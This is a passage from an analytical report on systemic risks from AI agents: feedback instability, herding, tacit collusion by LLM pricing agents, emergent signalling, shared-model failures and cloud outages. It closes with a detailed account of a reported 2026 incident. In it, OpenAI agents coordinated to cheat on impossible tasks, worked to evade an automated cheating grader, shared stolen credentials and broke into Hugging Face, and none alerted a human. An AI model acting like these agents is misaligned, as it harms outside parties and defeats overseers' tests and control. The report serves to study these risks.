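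Whether such faults would build up depends on how well people check each generation. Suppose each faulty behaviour in one generation would lead, on average, to 1.5 in the next without checks. If checks remove 20% of them, the number still grows by 20% per generation (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), but if checks remove 40%, it shrinks by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate how a modest improvement in checking could stop faults from building up.

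Experiments in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) suggest that one model can pass a trait to another without anyone noticing. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. In a similar test, number lists from a model with harmful tendencies made a copy more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had filtered the lists.

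In that experiment, the trait was passed on by accident, although the researchers had given it to the first model on purpose. To pass on its own aims deliberately, an agent would need a lasting aim, an opportunity to influence training and a way past the developer's checks. The DeepMind agents did break an explicit rule, but they broke it to score points on their current task, and nothing in the case suggests that they were trying to shape a future model. The evidence for accidental inheritance is therefore much stronger than the evidence for deliberate inheritance.

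A bug that makes a new model worse at mathematics or programming will show up in its test scores, and the developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But an unwanted aim may not lower any of those scores, so developers depend on safety tests to find it. Shah's findings are a reason for caution if agents run those tests too, because an agent that makes up data could report a test it never ran.

Using unrelated models for different parts of the work would help somewhat. In the owl experiments, the trait generally did not pass between models trained from different base models, so a developer could reduce that risk by generating the training data with an unrelated model. But this would not stop a trick like the one in the DeepMind experiment, which spread through messages and shared files that any capable model could read.

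## How can agents that each do their job destabilise a shared system?

The agents in the DeepMind experiment broke an explicit rule. Agents can also cause trouble without breaking any rule, as the two operators' agents did in the 600-megawatt example.

In the scenarios Darius and colleagues describe for their imagined power grid, trading agents follow one another into a price bubble, bidding agents learn to keep prices high, and control agents come to depend on signals that no engineer can read. The researchers drew these scenarios from work on markets and machine learning and did not observe them on a grid. The evidence is much stronger for some scenarios than for others.

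### Too many sensible responses

The simplest kind of instability doesn't require agents to trade or learn. *Agentic Microphysics* objects that lists of multi-agent risks can include a pattern such as herding but can't show which rules of interaction are enough to produce it. In a small invented example, we can work out exactly which rules are enough.

Suppose a bad forecast leads home agents to use 100 MW more in total than the grid operator planned. Each 100 MW of excess raises the price by 1 cent per kWh. Every agent follows the same reasonable rule, using 0.5 kW less than normal for each cent the price is above normal and 0.5 kW more for each cent it is below. All the agents update at the same moment, once per interval.

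With 100,000 agents, the 1-cent rise makes every home use 0.5 kW less than normal, which puts total consumption 50 MW below the plan. The price then falls to half a cent below normal, so each home uses 0.25 kW more than normal and consumption ends up 25 MW above the plan. The deviation halves each time, so the disturbance dies out.

With 300,000 agents, the same rule produces deviations of -150 MW and then 225 MW, and the swings keep growing. Yet every agent still uses less power when power is expensive, as its owner wants.

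Now suppose only half of the 300,000 agents, picked at random, update in each interval. The half that don't update keep their 50 MW share of the original excess. The other half go to 0.5 kW below normal, which contributes -75 MW. The total deviation is -25 MW, and the next is 6.25 MW.

To generalise, let $x_t$ be the deviation in interval $t$, and let $f$ be the share of agents that update. Let $g$ be the group's total response, meaning the number of megawatts by which all the agents together would cut consumption for each megawatt of excess. The agents that don't update contribute $(1-f)x_t$ to the next deviation, and those that do contribute $-fg\,x_t$, so

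$$x_{t+1} = (1-f)\,x_t - f g\, x_t = \left[1 - f(1+g)\right] x_t$$

| Agents | $g$ | $f$ | Factor | Deviations (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 1 | -0.5 | 100, -50, 25 |
| 300,000 | 1.5 | 1 | -1.5 | 100, -150, 225 |
| 300,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | -0.25 | 100, -25, 6.25 |

The disturbance dies out if the factor lies between -1 and 1, which requires $f < 2/(1+g)$. The grid in this example stays stable with fewer than 200,000 agents if they all update together, or fewer than 600,000 if half update at a time. With a million agents, fewer than a third can safely update at once.

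Staggering the updates therefore works only if someone knows roughly how many agents there are and how strongly they respond, and both can change. It also fails if something makes the agents update at the same time again, such as a new price published on the hour or the return of power after an outage.

### Herding

In the example above, a high price pushes consumption back towards the plan, only too hard. In herding, a rising price pushes the market further away from balance, because agents treat the rise as a reason to buy. Darius and colleagues describe four steps:

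1. **Signal.** Trading agents scan news and weather forecasts, and a minor item makes electricity look like a good purchase.
2. **Purchase.** Several agents buy at once, which raises the price slightly.
3. **Momentum.** Other agents and human traders, who buy whatever is rising, join in and push the price up further.
4. **Publicity.** Industry news outlets report the rise, which strengthens the original signal and attracts more buyers.

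(One trigger they suggest is an optimistic forecast for renewable power, which would normally make electricity cheaper. A forecast of weak wind fits the story better.)

How far the price goes depends on how many traders follow the trend. Suppose each 1-cent rise attracts enough buying to raise the price by another $h$ cents. An initial rise of 1 cent then grows to

$$1 + h + h^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-h}$$

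The price rises by 2 cents in total if $h$ is 0.5 and by 10 cents if $h$ is 0.9. If $h$ reaches 1, the price keeps rising until traders run out of money or something changes their minds, such as a power plant failing unexpectedly or some traders selling to take their profits. The price may then crash.

Darius and colleagues argue that even a short phase of imitation could do damage, though they accept that a mature trading agent would not follow prices up forever. They also consider markets with a mix of agents. Contrarian agents, which sell when prices look too high, would reduce $h$ and calm the market. Manipulative agents might buy a little to fake the start of a trend, then sell to the agents that follow it.

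Darius and colleagues cite some evidence that traders in energy markets herd, following one another more closely during large swings in the oil price and during crises such as COVID-19. But we can't infer from this research whether AI agents would do the same.

The best experimental evidence on AI agents covers only one part of herding, the willingness to drop good evidence and follow another agent. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of language-model agents for 15 kinds of failure in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In one test, five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second agent recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines support. The third, which the researchers had deliberately biased, recommended a worse one.

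In ten runs, the instructions did not mention the third agent's status, and the last two agents chose the correct treatment every time. In another ten, the instructions described the third agent as highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong. The last two agents then chose the worse treatment every time.

This small change in wording had a very large effect. But these agents deferred to a label rather than following the price as herding traders do, and nothing in the test could grow the way a bubble does.

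### The flash crash of 2010

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the best example of automated trading actually running out of control. US stock markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and quickly recovered. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the causes, and CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects their findings. Their preliminary report found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, according to Compliance Week.

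The final report traced the crash to one trader who set out to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts to protect an existing investment in shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

The rule probably looked cautious because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a large sale should do little harm. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If this doubles volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales also double, from 4,500 to 9,000, even though no new buyer has appeared.

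The sales also drove buyers away. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, which summarises the final report, describes important traders withdrawing from the markets until so few offers remained that some securities traded at absurd prices.

No program malfunctioned in the crash; the selling program followed its instructions, and the firms that withdrew were protecting themselves. The crash is therefore good evidence that sensible rules can together destabilise a real market. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because the selling program followed a fixed rule that did not take price into account. An agent that responded to price might have stopped selling during the collapse, or it might have sold faster to get ahead of further falls.

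### Tacit collusion

Herding makes prices swing, but tacit collusion can keep them steady and too high. In the scenario by Darius and colleagues, one aggregator's bidding agent tries a slightly higher price. A second aggregator's agent matches it, because it can keep its market share and earn more on each sale. The first agent earns more at the higher price, so it keeps that price or tries a higher one.

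The second agent could instead undercut the first and take most of its customers. Whether this pays depends on how the first agent responds. Suppose each firm earns €10,000 a day at the high price and €4,000 a day at the competitive price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns €18,000 on the first day, but the rival then charges the competitive price for ever, so both earn €4,000 a day.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model with this form of retaliation. Let $\delta$ be the value a firm places on €1 of profit tomorrow compared with €1 today. Keeping the high price pays if

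$$\frac{10{,}000}{1-\delta} \ge 18{,}000 + \frac{4{,}000\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out to $\delta \ge 8/14$, or about 0.57. A firm that sells electricity every day easily meets this condition, because a euro tomorrow is worth almost as much as a euro today. The harder part for a colluding firm is to notice that its rival has undercut it, since power markets don't always reveal who bid what.

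Language models can arrive at high prices without being trained to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in 42 runs of 300 rounds each. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and they were instructed only to maximise long-run profit. They consistently charged more than the competitive price. When reminded that a lower price usually sells more, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price.

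A newer model also set prices above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

To find the cause, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid price wars, and let the runs continue. The agent then set higher prices. So fear of a price war, or at least text that expresses it, helps keep prices up.

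Both firms in most of these runs used the same model with the same instructions, which real competitors may not do. Keppo and colleagues tested how much this matters, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
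| One patient agent, one older learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weaken collusion, but a difference in model size has little effect because the smaller model follows the larger one. Adding more sellers eventually weakens collusion too, although three agents charged more than two. These results suggest that a market with hundreds of independent aggregators is fairly safe from collusion. A market with three or four large generators is more exposed, and so is one where hundreds of aggregators let a handful of suppliers set their bids.

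The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where products are identical and customers buy only the cheapest, so competition should be strong. Agents that saw the full record of rival prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. In another setup, agents saw only a summary of past results and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 rounds. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the parts of the setup that determine whether prices stay high.

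The most direct evidence on electricity comes from *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), which simulated a network with seven nodes and four generators. A separate program ran each generator and learned by trial and error. Each program received data on its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not on the other programs' bids.

High profits in such a market don't prove collusion. If a power line is full, a generator near the customers can charge more simply because nobody else's electricity can reach them. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore looked for three further signs:

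- They forced one generator to bid for immediate profit. Under collusion, the others should lower their bids for a while as a punishment and then return to their old ones.
- They retrained the programs with little memory and little regard for future profit. If the high prices depended on collusion, they should fall.
- They checked whether undercutting would pay at first but lose money once everyone had responded.

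In some cases the programs kept profits high and showed signs of collusion, while in others profits were high without clear evidence of collusion. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a new power line could fix a bottleneck but might do nothing about collusion. The simulation leaves out a lot, including customers who use less when prices rise, so we can't use it to estimate how much collusion a real market would have.

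Huang and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They had three sellers set prices for ten rounds, ran each of three versions of the instructions five times, and counted collusion in one, none and three of the runs respectively. But they counted any steady rise in prices as collusion, and the sellers could message each other, so they could have agreed on prices openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents, which is not tacit collusion.

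### Signals that nobody designed

The third scenario starts with agents that must cooperate although each sees only part of the grid. Suppose two agents control the voltage at neighbouring substations, and training rewards them when the voltage stays steady at both. They can send each other numbers, which at first mean nothing. If the first agent happens to send a 7 before it lowers its voltage, and the second happens to respond well, training reinforces both habits. After many repetitions, 7 means "I am about to lower my voltage", although no engineer gave it that meaning.

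Such a code can be very efficient, so a utility would have good reason to want one. Darius and colleagues cite a system in which agents learned when a message was worth sending and sent 30% to 40% fewer messages while keeping the voltage at least as stable.

In the scenario, operators can't read the code, so they can't check it. The agents keep adapting, so the code's meaning drifts, and a security program that looks for abnormal messages no longer has a stable baseline to compare them with. Then something unusual happens, such as an equipment failure that never came up in training, or an attacker works out the code and sends false signals. The agents respond wrongly, and the operators can see the voltage changing but not why.

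In many simulations, agents trained together have invented codes, which is the first stage. The later stages, up to a blackout, are plausible, but nobody has tested them as a whole.

The kind of agent also matters, because agents that invent codes usually do so over long training, whereas a language-model agent is already trained when deployed. Huang and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could develop a secret code as they went along. One agent had to pass the number 35,000 to another, while a third blocked any message that appeared to contain a number. The first two had ten rounds per run to find a method, and they failed in all ten runs. The first agent's hints were either so obvious that the third blocked them or so vague that the second could not understand them.

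This is only mildly reassuring, because all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and had very little time. The DeepMind experiment also showed that agents that share plain English don't need a secret code to cause trouble, though people can at least read their messages afterwards.

Messages in plain English can also lose their meaning as agents pass them along. In another test by Huang and colleagues, one agent interpreted a technical report on a product, a second turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a third polished it. A separate model scored how far the result had drifted from the report, from 1 (accurate) to 10 (invented). The averages for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3, and the most common fault was leaving out a condition or limit. The same omission in a maintenance report could lead to an overloaded transformer, although such reports might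 drift less because advertising encourages exaggeration.

### What damping, reserves and price limits cover

A grid engineer could object that power systems have dealt with unstable feedback for a century. Damping weakens or slows responses so that swings die out, reserves cover sudden shortages, and electricity markets commonly limit how high or low prices can go.

These protections help a lot with the first problem. In the example of the 300,000 agents that update together, suppose the operator has 600 MW of reserves in each direction. With only these reserves as protection, the deviation exceeds them in the fifth interval, when it reaches about 760 MW. If the market also keeps the price within 2 cents of normal, no home changes its consumption by more than 1 kW, so the swings stop growing at 300 MW, which the reserves can cover.

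But consumption keeps jumping between 300 MW above the plan and 300 MW below it. Half of the reserves are now used to offset swings that the agents caused, and if a 600 MW power station fails at the wrong moment, the other half will not be enough. Only damping ends the swings, by reducing $f$ or $g$, and it has to get stronger as people install more agents.

Price limits or a pause in trading would also stop a bubble at some point. In the flash crash, the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. A pause is less useful for electricity, because homes and factories keep using power while the market is closed. The grid operator would have to decide which plants run until trading resumed.

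The three protections do little against collusion. Prices 22% above the competitive level could stay well below the legal limit, and supply would still match demand, so damping and reserves would have nothing to correct. If signals were invented, reserves could cover some of the lost power and give operators time, but would not help them find the cause. The protections also deal with one system at a time, so they help little if the same fault appears in telecoms or banking on the same day.

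A badly designed limit can even encourage the behaviour that it should prevent. Huang and colleagues had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut every request by the same proportion:

$$\text{units received} = \text{units requested} \times \left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2$$

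If all five ask for 4 units, they each get 4. But if one asks for 5 while the others still ask for 4, it gets about 4.5 and the others get 3.6 each. An agent gets the most for itself in that round by asking for 8, whatever the others do. When all five do this, each gets 2 units and half of the server sits idle.

The researchers tried telling the agents to put their own work first, to put avoiding the cuts first, or to do both. The last two instructions reduced the overload, but none of the three ended it, even though the agents saw a report on the cuts after every round. A fixed limit of 4 units per agent would have prevented the overload. A server's owner can impose such a limit, but on a grid with many owners, someone would first need the authority to set it.

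## How does one failure spread across sectors that use the same models?

A power grid, a bank and a phone network can fail on the same day because they all rely on one AI model and hit the same fault. In that case, none of the failures causes another. Failures can also cascade, starting in one system and spreading to others that depend on it, as when a blackout shuts down phone masts.

Failures that spread through a shared model need different remedies from failures that spread because one sector depends on another, though people often confuse the two. Giving the phone company a different AI model from the grid's might protect it from a fault in the grid's model, but it would still need batteries to keep its masts running in a blackout.

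### The arithmetic of a model monoculture

A model monoculture is reliance by many users on the same or closely similar AI models, so that their errors coincide. Suppose ten operators each face a 1% chance per day that their model fails. If the failures are independent, the probability that five or more happen on the same day is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{10-k}\approx 2.4\times 10^{-8}$$

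or about once in 41 million days, which is more than 110,000 years. If all ten use one model, they all fail together once in 100 days.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with any failure | about 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Days with five or more failures | about 1 in 41 million | 1 in 100 |

The average number of failures is the same, and operators that share a model have fewer days with any failure. Whether sharing is worse therefore depends on how the damage grows as more operators fail at once. If each failure loses one company a day's paperwork, the losses add up and sharing makes no difference. But if operators can cover for one another as long as most of them are working, scattered failures do little harm, while a joint failure could be a disaster. Infrastructure is mostly like this, because reserves are sized for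 a few failures at a time.

Real operators usually fall between the two columns. Suppose the ten use different models, but 5% of each model's failures come from something they all share, such as a cloud provider. All ten then fail together once in 2,000 days, or about every five and a half years. Because even a small shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk, using different models makes joint failures only 20 times rarer. Full independence would make them about 400,000 times rarer.

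### Different brands, similar mistakes

Developers train competing models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common there can end up in all of them and tends to produce the same wrong answer. Two products with different names may also run on the same underlying model, or on servers and software from the same company. If a server they share fails, both products stop working.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A buyer who picked those two for variety would have got almost none on those questions. The study also found that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong.

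Some of this agreement may come from faulty tests, as *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) concluded about some of its own results. All 37 models it tested missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 gave the same "wrong" answer to one of these questions, and 36 did to six others.

For an operator who has one model check another, the important number is how often both accept something false. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

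$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about 2.1% do, or about four times as many.

That correlation is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) from five families and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written answers. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims.

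They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation explains only about half of the joint errors, and the rest comes from how often each model is wrong. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would learn much more by testing the exact pair it plans to use than by checking that the models come from different families.

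These tests used fixed true-or-false claims, so they don't measure how often two agents running equipment would make the same dangerous mistake.

### A wrong note in the control room

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical control-room assistant that shows how a failure could spread. Their example has no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Two power lines each carry 250 MW towards a city, and each can safely carry 400 MW. An attacker alters a supplier's notice to give the limit as 550 MW.

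1. An alarm goes off on one line. The assistant reads the notice and recommends switching that line off, since the other one appears to have room for all 500 MW.
2. The advice looks like normal procedure, so the busy operator accepts it.
3. The second line is now 100 MW over its true limit. A protective relay disconnects it, and the power shifts onto a neighbouring company's lines, which come under strain.
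4. A repair-planning tool reads the same notice and recommends putting the line back into service at 500 MW. The relay disconnects it again.

The last step is the most distinctive because the failure doesn't remove the false information, so other tools keep using it and recovery takes longer. A conventional power-flow solver wouldn't catch the error, because it would correctly calculate a flow of 500 MW and then compare it with the wrong limit. To find the error, somebody would have to check the limit against a separate record.

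If the neighbouring lines also fail, the blackout cascades into other sectors by cutting power to water pumps and phone masts. If the supplier sent the same notice to several grid companies, each could make the same mistake independently, and both kinds of spread would then happen together.

Thapa and colleagues worry that automated systems could spread such errors faster than people can investigate them. They admit that the evidence is thin. Of the sources they reviewed, 23 dealt with spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence.

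### Infrastructure needs AI, and AI needs infrastructure

The blackout could also disrupt the assistant itself. Pendleton and colleagues stress that AI is becoming essential to energy, transport and communications, while also depending on data centres, electricity, water and telecoms. They compare this dependence with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

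Suppose a grid company uses agents in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power after a blackout. If the blackout outlasts the data centre's backup supply, or cuts the connection to it, the company loses the agents when it needs them. Restoration slows, which keeps the data centre offline longer. The company can break this loop by keeping a local copy of the software on its own backup power, or by keeping staff who can plan the restoration by hand.

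A power fault has already taken down cloud services, which is half of this loop. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres, and a wrongly configured controller made the problem worse. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports about six hours of trouble for banks, courts and hospitals. The other half, in which a cloud failure takes down the power supply, would require a grid that can't run without the cloud.

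### Two cloud outages

Cloud companies' reports on their own outages are some of the best evidence on how failures cascade. Agents that run on a cloud service stop when it does, so the following two outages are relevant even though neither involved a failure of an AI model.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of a program install new address lists, so that the work continues if one copy fails. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another copy, which had just installed the new list, then deleted outdated lists, including the one now in use.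 This left the database with no address, and the software couldn't restore it.

Each copy was doing its job, and the backup arrangement itself made the clash possible. Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted almost 12 hours more:

- The system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of its physical machines. It tried to reconnect to all of them, fell behind and stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this.
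- Once new servers could start again, a backlog delayed their network connections.
- Automatic health checks then failed on servers that were actually fine, and removed them from service.

Customers' call centres also had trouble, with callers hearing busy tones or silence. AWS doesn't say which sectors its affected customers belonged to.

Press reports give a better idea of the sectors in a larger outage at Microsoft, which began on 12 November 2026. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), and affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Haranas. (That may only mean that the two AI companies' staff lost email, not that their models stopped.)

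Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows, which surfaced when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic.

Moving work from failed servers to the remaining ones normally keeps a service running, but it can also spread a failure. If ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and one fails, the other nine rise to 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would need to run at 106%. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a containment system also failed during the outage.

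### What this means for banks

Financial regulators have studied both kinds of spread for longer than most. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system. They list five sources of systemic risk:

- Banks fund long-term loans with money that customers can withdraw at any time.
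- Many institutions are exposed to the same danger.
- Institutions are tied to one another, so losses pass between them.
- A critical service has few suppliers.
- Heavy borrowing makes booms and busts larger.

They find that reliance on a few AI providers and the use of similar models each add to four of the five. This count doesn't measure how strong the connections are, but it suggests that the usual stress tests, which track what banks owe one another, can miss that the banks all use the same model. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that an AI failure in the energy grid or a telecoms network could quickly become a financial crisis by paralysing digital payments.

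They nevertheless think that regulators' existing tools, such as capital requirements and automatic trading halts, can with some refinements manage these risks. That seems reasonable for losses and panics. But extra capital won't bring a payment system back online, and AI providers are outside financial regulators' authority.

In the International Monetary Fund's June 2026 note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger from deliberate attacks is their scale, more than new kinds of attack. AI can find a weakness in widely used software and help attackers exploit it at many institutions before they can respond. The note cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to others on the network, 65%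 less than a year earlier.

### Can one patch fix everything?

Defenders of shared models point out that a supplier can repair one model for everybody at once. If ten operators use ten models, each has to find and fix its own faults, and the weakest team may never do so. A large supplier also hears about problems from more users. After its outage, AWS switched off the faulty address software worldwide, faster than ten separate companies could have.

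This argument is strong for faults that appear at one user first or do little harm each time. In the example of the ten operators, if better maintenance makes the shared model ten times more reliable, the average number of failures falls by 90%. But all ten operators still fail together once in 1,000 days, and a later patch can't undo the first joint failure.

Updates can also spread faults. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect behind the outage, which hit 74 countries, came from a July update. Suppliers can reduce this danger by sending an update to a small share of users first, but a trial of a week or two would probably have missed this defect, which stayed hidden for about four months.

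A bad update can even prevent devices from being repaired automatically. Cecchetti and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 (they misdate it to 2025), which disabled millions of Windows devices that each had to be repaired manually.

Fixing a flaw "everywhere at once" also requires every user to install the patch. Adrian and colleagues warn that financial institutions in poorer countries may be slow to install patches, and infrastructure operators often have to wait for a chance to test them. Installing patches in a hurry is also risky. After Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, Chase and Apple all had outages within a week in November 2026, Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software. The head of research at the outage tracker Downdetector saw "a bit of a coincidence", according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). Officials had no evidence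 that the outages were connected, so Warner's explanation is unproven.

The ability to patch a shared model is a good reason to use one for work that can wait a day, such as sorting maintenance requests, but work that can't stop still needs a backup. A second brand of model may make the same mistakes and may run on the same cloud, so it is safer to have a backup that needs neither a model nor the cloud, such as fixed control rules on local equipment or a trained crew. Such a backup is easy to cut because it costs money every year and may go unused for a decade.

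## What have groups of AI agents done when they could communicate?

Agents that share a model can make the same mistake without communicating. If they can exchange messages, they can also divide up work, recruit helpers and persuade one another to do things. The most direct evidence comes from unplanned incidents at OpenAI in 2026. The best documented involved about 1,200 agents, while the DeepMind experiment had 100. Experiments have been smaller than these incidents, but they give better evidence about causes because the researchers chose the conditions.

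### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model that the company called "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

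The test itself helped to start the trouble. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which was an accident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that others were working in parallel and asked them for help. Things then moved quickly:

- **8 July.** An agent opened the main board in the evening. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
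- **9 July.** Coordinators began to organise large projects, all aimed at getting a passing score on impossible tasks.
- **10 July.** An agent obtained working login details for Hugging Face and shared them.
- **11 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join in.
- **12 July.** A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had classed as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why.
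- **13 July.** Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running.

Most of the attacking agents were looking for information about how OpenAI would score their tasks. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), they reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped software the agents had altered.

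Much of this effort went into getting past an automated grader that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. The agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that such a grader would search their records for cheating. Hundreds of them worked on this for days, and by 13 July they still hadn't found the general method of cheating they wanted.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in it. That rate may not hold for OpenAI's agents as a whole, because the agents that found the board were usually already trying to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the board. The others may have behaved well, or they may never have come across it.

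### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but was allowed to use much more computing power. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over.

On 9 July the newcomer sent about 20% of all assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of the work they accepted, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this one coordinator. Its share of assignments fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took charge of the attack.

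The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could "own" a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When a shared file vanished and its owner didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded a backup. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules worked less well when an agent proposed a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None of them answered in time, so the agent went ahead.

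On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, so that others could check who had sent them. METR counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had posted keys for checking signatures, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Because some experiments could crash the agent that tried them, coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced its test and never reported back, and within about ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. When another recruit hesitated, a fellow agent told it that its task was already lost, but the result "saves hundreds". The recruit's reasoning suggests that it then agreed, but METR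 couldn't confirm what happened.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and objections sometimes had an effect. When another agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

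In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents refused to cheat and warned others. The models differed, and so did the selection of agents, since the DeepMind group included agents that had never looked for a way to cheat. Some of OpenAI's agents also wrote that they had nobody to tell.

### Limits of the investigation

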